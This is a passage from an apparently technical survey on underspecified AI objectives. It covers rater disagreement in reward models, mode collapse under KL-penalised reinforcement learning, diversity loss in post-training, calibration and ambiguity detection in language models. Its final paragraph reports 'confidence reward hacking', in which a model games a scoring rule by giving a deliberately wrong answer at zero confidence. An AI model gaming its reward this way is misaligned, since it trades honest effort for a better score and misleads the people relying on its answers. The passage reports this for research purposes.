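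An agent can recognise a hard choice without being able to resolve it. Wang defines resolving it as forming a preference through deliberation. For Sartre's student, that would mean changing what he cares about. Wang doubts that AI agents could do this, because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as people do. Even systems that adjust their own rewards follow rules that people wrote. An agent could draw one of the permissible weights at random and keep it, but Wang wouldn't count that as resolving the choice.

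He is also unsure that anyone should want agents that can revise their objectives, since they may revise them in a direction nobody wanted. The alternatives are to hand the choice to a person or to pick at random. A self-driving car can't hand over every difficult trade-off between safety and speed, and picking at random seems wrong when the stakes are high. But an assistant that plans someone's holiday does little harm if it can't revise its objectives, because it's the traveller's holiday and she should decide what she cares about.

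### Is it only ignorance?

A minority of philosophers, known as *epistemicists*, think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people facing hard choices just can't tell which. Wang cites Paul Forrester's 2022 defence of this view and disagrees, but doesn't argue against it.

Epistemicists can explain the small-improvement test. Suppose your estimate of Barcelona's true lead over Lisbon is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. An improvement worth 1 to Lisbon raises the probability that it's the better choice from 50% to only 54%, so you may still feel unable to choose even though one city really is better. The test therefore can't prove incommensurability unless you have already ruled out ignorance.

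Wang would reply that Sartre's student could know every consequence of both options and still be torn. Most philosophers in the field agree with him. An epistemicist would answer that the student still doesn't know how much each consequence matters. It's hard to see what observation could settle this, but whether an answer exists matters in practice. If one does, a system has a reason to keep probabilities and help the person think further. If not, those probabilities aren't about anything, and more questions will only wear the person out.

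### Raters who want different things

A group may have no single goal even when each person in it has a clear one. Suppose a developer collects ratings of three responses to "make the report shorter": cutting whole chapters, trimming sentences, and leaving the report unchanged. Two groups of raters rank the responses differently, and none of the raters makes a mistake.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
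|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmers (60%) | Cut chapters | Trim sentences | Unchanged |
| Careful readers (40%) | Trim sentences | Unchanged | Cut chapters |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 what an ordinary reward model learns from such data if it can't see which group each rater belongs to. It ranks the responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which in effect scores each response by how often it beats the others:

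| Response | Beats cutting chapters | Beats trimming | Beats unchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut chapters | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Trim sentences | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model therefore scores trimming highest, although 60% of raters would rather cut chapters. If the developer had never included the unchanged report, cutting chapters would have scored highest. Trimming may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose it as one, and the single score doesn't show that raters disagreed. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only make the percentages more precise.

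Siththaranjan and co-authors proposed training the reward model to give each response a range of scores instead of one. Cutting chapters would then get a wide range, because some raters love it and others hate it. A wide range shows that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't identify which group a particular user belongs to. The user can usually provide that information herself. One way to use her answer is HyRe's method, which reweights many heads using a few of her own labels.

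### What to report

If there is an intended goal but the data haven't revealed it, the report should list the candidate goals with their probabilities and say where they differ. For example, after watching Alice on dry days, a robot could report that it doesn't know whether she minds getting wet, and that this made no difference on those days but matters in the rain. The report should also state any assumption that no data could test, such as that Alice generally acts to get what she wants.

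If there is no single goal, a probability is misleading. "Lisbon, 50%" suggests that the traveller has a hidden preference that the system might find with more work. She needs a list of the options that shows what she would give up with each. Lisbon is cheaper, but she would miss Gaudí's buildings in Barcelona. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States in which Bertsimas and co-authors simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers and discarded those that were worse on some measures and better on none. They showed how the remaining rules would affect deaths, the distance livers travel and differences between regions, and left the decision to policymakers.

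When people disagree, the list should also include how many want each option and who would be worse off with it. A developer who learns that 60% of raters want chapters cut, and that the other 40% rank this option last, can decide to ask each user instead of training one compromise into the model.

A system can't tell from choices alone which of these cases it faces. A couple who book Lisbon half the time may be unsure, indifferent or torn, or one of them may prefer Lisbon and the other Barcelona. It would help to ask them whether a small discount would settle the choice, and whether any new information would. If the answers are unclear, the list is the safer report, because the facts about what each city costs and offers are true whether or not the couple have a preference to discover.

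## Can a system that descends to a minimum hold several solutions?

A system can report several candidate goals only if it still has more than one when training ends. Ordinary training by gradient descent produces a single network, which can represent several solutions only if its output can encode more than one and keeping them lowers the loss.

### The average of two right answers

Suppose Alice's robot learns to steer around a boulder by copying drivers, half of whom swerve left (−1) and half right (+1). The loss is the squared gap between the robot's output q and what the driver did, which averages

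½(q + 1)² + ½(q − 1)² = q² + 1

The average loss is lowest at q = 0, so the robot drives straight into the boulder. Swerving right would be safe, but its average loss is 2 instead of 1.

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that with unlimited data a flexible network trained on squared error returns the average of the answers for each input, and pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. If the correct answers are −1 and 1, each equally likely, the network returns 0. The remaining loss, which is 1 in this example, measures how much the answers vary. But a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 would give the same average and loss, so we can't tell from them that there are two separate answers. Classification largely avoids the problem, because the average of labels coded 0 and 1 is the probability of each class.

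To remedy this, Bishop had the network describe a mixture of bell curves. For each input, it outputs a weight, a centre and a width for every curve, and training minimises the negative log of the density that the mixture gives to the correct answer. Two curves at −1 and +1, each with weight ½ and a standard deviation of 0.1, give the drivers' choices a density of about 2, while one curve with mean 0 and variance 1 gives them 0.24. The pair therefore has a lower loss, so descent favours it, and one set of parameters represents both answers.

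This works because the drivers' data contain both answers for the same boulder, but the army's photographs contain no answer for a US tank in sunshine. A mixture density network trained on them could learn brightness and be confident about that tank, because its loss doesn't reward an even split between the two answers there. A richer output helps represent variety in the data, but it doesn't supply the solutions that an underspecified objective leaves open.

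### Fitting one peak to two

Many training methods fit one probability distribution to another by minimising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them. It has two directions. If p is the target and q is the fitted distribution, they are

forward: D(p‖q) = the average of log(p/q) over draws from p

reverse: D(q‖p) = the average of log(q/p) over draws from q

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3, and the fitted distribution must be a single bell curve.

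| Direction | Fitted mean | Fitted variance | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 10 | about 0.46 |
| Reverse | near 3 or near −3 | about 1 | about 0.69 |

The forward fit has the same mean as the target and the same variance, which is 1 within each peak plus 3² because each peak is 3 from the centre. It covers both peaks by putting its highest density at 0, midway between them, where the target has almost none. The fit's density there is about 28 times the target's.

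The reverse fit covers one peak well and misses the other. Around +3, the fitted curve is twice as high as the target, so the log of their ratio is about log 2, or 0.69. *TMPO* (2026) explains in general why the forward and reverse fits differ. The forward divergence becomes infinite if the fitted distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the target, but the reverse divergence adds no penalty where the fitted distribution has zero probability, however much the target has there.

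The reverse fit doesn't show that a peak is missing, because a target with only one peak would also give a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The leftover 0.69 would reveal the missing peak, but in practice people usually know the target only up to an unknown constant factor, so they can't detect a constant of this kind.

However, both fits fail only because one bell curve can't match two peaks. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that a sufficiently flexible distribution can match both peaks whichever direction of the KL divergence training minimises. *TMPO* proves that if the forward divergence is below δ, no outcome's probability is off by more than √(δ/2), which is 0.1 for δ = 0.02. The same bound holds for the reverse divergence, although the paper presents it as an advantage over reverse-KL training. A reverse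 divergence of 0.02 would therefore also rule out losing a peak that has half the probability.

A language model can assign almost any probabilities to its responses, so a single bell curve describes it poorly. If such a model loses a solution, the more likely causes are that the target has only one high peak or that training doesn't reach the target.

### Descent on an energy

Some systems also use descent to produce each answer. An *energy-based model* gives every pair of input and answer a number, its energy, which is low if the two go well together. In the *Energy-Based Transformers* of Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), the system begins with a random answer y and repeatedly moves it downhill:

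y ← y − α × (slope of the energy at y)

where α is the step size. Suppose the energy for steering around the boulder is (y² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1 and a hill of height 1 between them. With α = 0.1, a start at 0.2 moves to 0.28 and eventually reaches +1, while a start at −0.2 ends at −1. The energy function holds both answers, but each run returns only one, and the starting point decides which.

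The simplest way to find both solutions is to restart from several random points. If each solution is equally likely, five starts have only a 1 in 16 chance of all ending at the same one. Gladstone and colleagues also use several starts, but they keep only the answer with the lowest energy, which is sensible when the aim is one good answer. To report a tie, the system would have to keep all the near-optimal answers.

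As with the members of a deep ensemble, the share of restarts that reach a minimum isn't that minimum's probability. *Langevin sampling* can estimate the probability. It adds random noise to each downhill step, so it never settles at a minimum. The noise has a typical size of √(2α), where α is the step size. If the steps are small and the run is long enough, the share of time it spends near each answer approaches that answer's probability, taken as proportional to exp(−energy).

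A run has difficulty crossing the hills between minima. The time between crossings grows roughly as the exponential of the hill's height, so raising the hill from 1 to 10 makes crossings about e⁹, or 8,000, times rarer. A run may then stay at +1 throughout, with no sign that −1 exists. Restarts find separate minima sooner, but they don't reliably show what share each minimum should have.

Gladstone and colleagues add noise of this kind during training so that the model explores more of the landscape. They tested small language models on unfamiliar text and measured the improvement in *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For models trained with noise, taking more steps improved perplexity by 7.2%, and also choosing the best of several candidates raised the improvement to 18.7%. For models trained without noise, the figures were 17.2% and 17.0%, so choosing among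 candidates didn't help. Perhaps the different starting points all led to much the same answer, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

These models currently struggle when there are many modes, such as when generating varied images of one class. The paper suggests that training pushes the energy towards a convex shape, like a single bowl. Squared error would do this in the boulder problem. Training compares the end of each descent with a driver's choice, but the random start carries no information about which way that driver went, so the end point with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0, from every start. Text is easier because the system refines a probability distribution over the next word, and one minimum can spread probability over several words.

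### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers often use reinforcement learning to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. *Mode collapse* is common at this stage. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a policy concentrating on a few high-reward responses and suppressing others that are equally valid. Developers usually include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the model they started from. Training then maximises

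average reward − β × D(π‖π_ref)

where π is the current model and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each response y has a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward. The odds between two responses are therefore their odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap/β).

Suppose a user writes "make the report shorter", and the model can either trim sentences or cut chapters.

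| Odds before (trim : cut) | Reward of trimming minus reward of cutting | β | Odds at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 0 | any | 9 : 1 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.6 : 1 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 148 : 1 |
| 9 : 1 | −0.022 | 0.01 | 1 : 1 |

If two solutions earn equal rewards, the model keeps its earlier preference between them, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 don't change. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that the same is true of a penalty in the forward direction, so switching direction wouldn't help. When the rewards differ, a weak penalty greatly magnifies the gap. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better-rewarded solution by more than 10⁴³.

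Differences between raters produce gaps of this size. If 60% of raters prefer cutting chapters to trimming sentences and 40% prefer the opposite, a standard reward model that sees only these two responses scores cutting higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting policy chooses each equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy cuts chapters about 58 times as often as it trims sentences. A policy that matched the raters' preferences would cut chapters only 1.5 times as often.

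*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that every action the reference model might take keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, but a second solution with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost never be sampled.

The reverse KL divergence doesn't cause the collapse to one solution. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence from the optimum, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which that optimum is a mixture with two peaks. If the usual rewards and settings define a target with one high peak, better optimisation only brings the model closer to that target.

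### Equal rewards can still end in one answer

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to produce 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. At several settings of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum, because equal rewards never make the originally less likely answer the more likely one, so something in the training process must also have contributed.

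Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such process. They analyse training that maximises the average reward with no penalty. Let a response's advantage, a, be its reward minus the model's current average reward, and let p be its probability. For responses 1 and 2,

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

The model learns only from responses it produces, so each response's update is scaled by that response's probability. Suppose the model trims sentences 60% of the time, cuts chapters 20% of the time and returns the report unchanged 20% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so trimming and cutting both have an advantage of 0.2. The log of the ratio of trimming's probability to cutting's grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the model increasingly favors trimming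 even though both earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues go too far for this example when they call collapse inevitable and say that the ratio grows exponentially. As the unchanged reports become rare, both advantages shrink towards 0 and the growth slows. If the model produced only the two good responses, their odds would stop changing. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards the reference model's if it is strong enough and training lasts long enough.

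Both groups correct the problem by changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, picks a good response with high probability under the reference model and raises the reward of every other good response just enough to make all of them equally probable at the optimum. In the last row of the table, the bonus for cutting chapters was 0.022. With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

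The results were less clear for a chat model trained on open-ended requests. It gave an average of 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after training with either of two ordinary methods, and 4.6 after training with the better version of MARA. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 with that version, about the same as with the ordinary methods.

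Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the response occurs, which cancels the extra weight that frequent responses get in the update. If 12 of 16 samples trim sentences and 4 cut chapters, a reward of 1 becomes 1/0.75 ≈ 1.3 for trimming sentences and 1/0.25 = 4 for cutting chapters. The method requires a way to tell which samples count as the same solution. It also can't help a solution that never appears among the 16 samples, because that solution has no reward to raise.

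### Matching a distribution of rewards

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is designed to produce varied answers. It builds each answer in steps, such as a molecule piece by piece, and is trained to produce each finished answer with a probability proportional to its reward. You can picture water flowing from an empty answer, through partly built ones, to the finished ones. The flow into each partly built answer must equal the flow out, and the flow into each finished answer must equal its reward. Training penalises any mismatch. If the only two finished answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the total flow is 4 and the network should produce them 75% and 25% of the time.

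Small gaps in reward then have small effects. Rewards of 1 and 0.95 give odds of about 1.05 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 in the earlier table. The Scientist AI proposal needs this kind of target for its theories.

The drawback is that many poor answers can together outweigh a good one. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have 0.1 each, the network should produce the good one only about 1% of the time. A designer can widen the gaps between rewards, for example by raising them to a high power, but that again magnifies small ones.

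*FlowRL* (2025) brought reward matching to reasoning language models. It minimises the reverse KL divergence between the model and a distribution based on the rewards, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Turning rewards into probabilities requires their total, which an extra network has to estimate for each prompt. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that this network can make training unstable, and removes it. GFlowRL worked on models with up to 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 in competitive programming. These results show that reward matching can work at scale, but not how many of the equally good solutions a model retained, which is hard to measure without a complete list.

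Sinha and colleagues tested their method on a problem with a complete list of solutions. A program moved through a grid with several equally good regions and chose where to stop. They compared their method with FlowRL and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others to the same prompt. They measured error as the distance between where the program stopped and where it would have stopped if it had matched the rewards exactly.

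| Grid | Equally good regions | Error of GRPO and FlowRL | Error of reward scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 4 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Four dimensions | 16 | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |

On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL both put most of their probability on one region, while reward scaling covered all four. FlowRL's target includes every region, so a model trained toward a target with several peaks may still end up with only one. Reward scaling removed 89% of the error on this grid but only 29% on the four-dimensional one. Even the four-dimensional grid has only sixteen regions, far fewer than the ways a person might shorten a report, so it's too early to say that any of these methods reliably keeps every solution.

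### How much variety language models lose

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They gave 13 copies, each with about 7 billion parameters, prompts from 15 tasks and collected 16 answers to each prompt. On average, the 16 answers contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings before post-training and about 1.8 after it.

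The stages were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning. The Think line of models writes out its reasoning before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. The table shows changes in the variety of meanings as percentages of the original model's variety.

| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
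|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, even though it minimises the forward divergence, the direction that covers every peak (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). But it covers only the peaks in its training data. The Think models learned from the answers of two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the damage to that narrow source. The Instruct models learned from several sources and were damaged less at this stage, but their fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more sources.

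The models that skipped the first two stages kept nearly all their variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss. But on a set of school maths problems, it removed 37% of the original variety from the Instruct line.

Some of the variety lost in post-training was worthless because it came from wrong answers. To separate this from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct ones. They found that 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

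They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing, by making the Think models answer immediately. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety hardly changed, so the narrowing was in the parameters.

### Solutions that samples don't show

A model can hold a solution that it almost never produces. At odds of 148 to 1 against, cutting chapters has a probability of about 0.7%, and 16 samples have a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The same model may cut chapters well when asked.

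Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured these abilities separately. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three language models towards one end and tested copies from different points in training in three ways:

1. Ask the question neutrally, to find the model's default.
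2. Describe one end of the value and tell the model to answer accordingly, to find whether people can still steer it.
3. Describe one end and ask which answer matches it, to find whether the model can still recognise that view.

The models' default answers changed first. With supervised fine-tuning, the models gave the trained answer to nearly every neutral question early in the first pass through the data. They became harder to steer as training continued, and in most cases where steering failed, the model also couldn't recognise the matching answer. This happened on new topics too. At some points in training, a model could no longer choose the opposing answer from two options but could still argue for it in its own words. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss a solution that the parameters still hold.

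Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the ability to follow the opposing view and left the default mostly unchanged. A model can therefore have one default and still produce alternatives on request. Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided data to isolate this effect, so their results don't show how strong it is in the assistants people use.

Varied samples don't prove that a model holds several solutions, either. When the Think models wrote stories, measured variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while measured variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who read a few of the stories might notice the different words and miss that the content had become more alike.

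A classifier's parameters may encode features that could support another solution, even if no output uses them. A network that classifies tank photos by brightness might also detect turrets in its layers but give them no weight in its output. The heads in DivDis share most of one network but make different predictions, so a single descent can produce several usable solutions if the designer adds an output for each and a loss that keeps their predictions different.

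Dierking and colleagues propose something similar for language models. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, another model classifies each response by the view it expresses, and training maximises reward while keeping the views close to those frequencies. For requests to shorten a report, a developer could specify that 60% of responses cut chapters and 40% trim sentences. But a user who asks once gets only one shortened report, and she can't know that her request had another reading unless the response mentions it.

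## Does stated confidence reveal that an objective was underspecified?

If a language model cuts chapters without mentioning that it could have trimmed sentences, a low stated confidence would warn the user that something was unclear. This helps only if the model's confidence falls when several solutions are equally good, and good calibration doesn't ensure that. A classifier that uses tank type and one that uses brightness can both be fully confident and always right about the photographs from the army's original two days, so both are perfectly calibrated on those photographs. Given a US tank in sunshine, both are still fully confident, but one answers "US" and the other "Soviet".

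### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers nₘ in that bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Weighted gap |
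|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.125, and a perfectly calibrated model would have 0.

In 2017, Guo and co-authors found that modern image classifiers were often too confident. They corrected this by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen to fit held-out data. The same correction would make the tank classifiers worse. They classify every held-out image correctly, so the best-fitting number would push their confidence even closer to 100%, including on the sunny US tank.

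*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which language models were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

A low ECE can also be uninformative. A model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Like the guarantee in conformal prediction, a low ECE applies only to data like the test data.

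Adding 100 photographs of US tanks in sunshine to the test doesn't solve this. A system that labels each one "Soviet" with 70% confidence will be right about all of them or none, so its confidence will differ from its accuracy by 0.3 or 0.7, and it will look badly calibrated either way. Testing such probabilities requires checking, across many separate ties, whether the solutions given 0.7 were the intended ones about 70% of the time.

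### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier loss, which pairwise reconciliation used to compare models, is one example. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is 0 only when q equals p. With p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.3 for stating 1. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit.

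Neither rule can distinguish between the two tank classifiers, because both have a loss of 0 on every photograph the army has. A third classifier that split its probability evenly for the sunny US tank would score no better, because the army has no photograph of that case and scoring rules reward doubt only on cases that are scored.

### Three kinds of doubt in one number

A confidence of 70% can have several causes, and they call for different responses:

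| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome | A clerk mislabels 30% of the photographs at random | More careful labelling |
| Lack of knowledge | Trees hide most of the tank, and the network has seen few such pictures | More examples or a better picture |
| Two readings of the goal | The army may have meant tank type or brightness | Asking the army |

Language models also get questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a desert animal. Their answers may then vary even if they have learned the subject well.

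Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions to separate some of these causes. One question in each set had a single right answer, another accepted any of several answers, and the third lacked a detail a person would need to answer it. They then tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. One was *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups.

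They scored each measure by rejecting the model's least certain answers first. A score of 1 means this worked as well as rejecting the worst answers first, and 0 means it worked no better than rejecting answers at random. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification counted as correct.

| Measure | One right answer | Any of several right answers | Mix of clear and ambiguous questions |
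|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All 16 measures did worse in the second and third columns, but for opposite reasons. If N answers are equally good and a model spreads its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/N, so good answers look more doubtful as N grows. With ambiguous questions, the models usually settled on one reading and answered consistently, so they appeared more certain than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions. Yet *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise ambiguity when asked about it directly.

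These drops may be larger or smaller in the best current systems, because Goloburda and colleagues didn't test reasoning models and the strongest model they used was GPT-4.1.

### Separating readings from ignorance

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that gives each name half the time may have learned both answers, or it may be guessing. Its semantic entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, in both cases.

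In 2024, Hou and co-authors proposed clarification ensembling to tell these cases apart. The model rewrites the question into several clearer versions and answers each one repeatedly. The method then takes the entropy of all the answers together and subtracts the average entropy within each version. The difference measures the variation that comes from the choice of reading.

| Model | Entropy of all answers | Average entropy within each version | Difference |
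|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both films | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Guesses between the two names | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Answers "Johansson" for both films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) describes the failure in the last row. The question is just as ambiguous as before, but the ambiguity doesn't show because the model lacks knowledge about one film. The opposite error happens when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same reading. Two readings can also have the same right answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether you measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. This problem occurs throughout the tank data, so finding the tie there requires comparing the rules rather than the labels.

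Nahum and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty without any answers:

1. Ask a language model for clearer versions of the question.
2. Group the versions that have the same meaning.
3. Optionally, ask the model how plausible each meaning is.
4. Calculate the entropy over the meanings.

They tested this with three models on trivia questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, which is 50% for guessing. Their best version averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. But clarification ensembling was slightly ahead with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on trivia questions, at 72.0% to 71.5%.

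They also found direct evidence that a model's ignorance distorts answer-based methods. When they kept the clarifications the same but had a smaller Claude model answer them instead of a larger one, the score on trivia questions fell by up to 4.2 points, although the questions were no less ambiguous. Even the new method ranks a clear item above an ambiguous one more than a third of the time, so a user couldn't rely on it to warn her of ambiguity.

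A model can't report a reading that it doesn't think of. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, build this limit into their method, APA. They give the example of a question about a "national championship", which seems clear to a model that knows of only one. APA works as follows:

1. Collect the questions that the model handles wrongly.
2. Have the model add details to each question to make it clearer, and measure how far the average entropy per word (strictly, per token) falls from the original question to the new one. If the drop exceeds a threshold, treat the question as ambiguous.
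3. Write a request for clarification for each ambiguous question, using either a stock phrase or the model's own words.
4. Train the model on these, together with an equal number of questions it already answered correctly.

The researchers measured success by F1, which is high only if a model flags most ambiguous questions and few clear ones. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 83.5 on ambiguous trivia questions after training on 1,382 examples, compared with 76.4 after training on all 10,036 examples with the data set's own labels. On questions that were ambiguous about place, the scores were much closer, at 41.8 and 41.3. One weakness is that the entropy in step 2 concerns the wording of the question. A longer question may have more predictable words, so entropy could fall even if the original question was clear.

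Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, which covers every valid answer to a question, from *model ambiguity*, which covers only those within a given model's knowledge. Their method, CircleClar, repeatedly prompts a model for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a version of the question that should lead to it, then answers that version several times. CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model reliably gives it again. For example, it keeps "Johansson" if the model writes a question about the 2016 film and reliably answers it with "Johansson".

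This test should reject wild guesses but could accept a wrong answer in which the model is confident. CircleClar recovered the valid answers better than the methods it was compared with in seven of twelve combinations of model and data set. Larger models identified more of the valid answers, though even the strongest identified far fewer than existed.

Model ambiguity helps decide what a model can answer, but the army needs to know about world ambiguity. If the army's network never learned to detect turrets, none of these methods would find tank type among its readings.

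### When models agree

Asking several different models might reveal readings that one of them misses. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, put each query to five language models, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy. They treat a query as unclear if the entropy is at least 0.45. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.50, so any disagreement at all is enough. They compared this with taking repeated answers from one model, on three sets of test queries:

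| Test set | Queries that need clarification | Flagged using one model | Flagged using five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 62% | 54% | 78% |
| IN3 | 88% | 34% | 73% |
| CLAMBER | 50% | 31% | 61% |

Comparing answers from five models caught cases that repeated answers from one model missed, but the method still made errors. These rates imply that on IN3, at least 15% of all queries needed clarification even though all five models gave the same answer. They also imply that on ClariLM-test, the method flagged at least 16% of queries that were already clear.

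Yang and colleagues combine disagreement among five models with a separate model's judgment of whether the query is missing important information. Another model settles any conflict between the two signals, which occurred on 52% of the training examples. For unclear queries, the system drafts three questions, simulates the user's reply to each and keeps the question whose reply most reduces disagreement among the five models. The researchers then train one small model on the results, so users don't have to wait for five models to answer.

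A model trained using only the entropy signal to decide which queries were unclear classified 48.6% of the CLAMBER queries correctly. Half of those queries need clarification, so random guessing would do about as well. Using both signals raised accuracy to 62.0%, and further training with reinforcement learning raised it to 65.2%. On IN3, the final model reached 87.0%, but always asking for clarification would have reached 88%.

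Agreement among models is weak evidence that an objective is fully specified if the models share a bias. Suppose half of all objectives are underspecified, and five models agree 90% of the time when an objective is fully specified. If an underspecified objective has two solutions and each model is equally likely to learn either, all five agree 1 time in 16, and their agreement lowers the probability that the objective is underspecified from 50% to about 6%. But if each model has a 95% chance of learning the same solution, as with brightness in the earlier ensemble of five, all five agree 77% of the time, and their agreement lowers the probability only to 46%.

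Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well share a default reading of a request. If so, adding more models would help little. Lee, Yao and Finn designed DivDis to avoid this problem in classifiers.

### Training models to state confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers rewards a model equally for a lucky guess and for a right answer it was sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and use the reward

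correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some proper scoring rules can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls gaming of this general kind "confidence reward hacking" and reports finding it on practical data sets.

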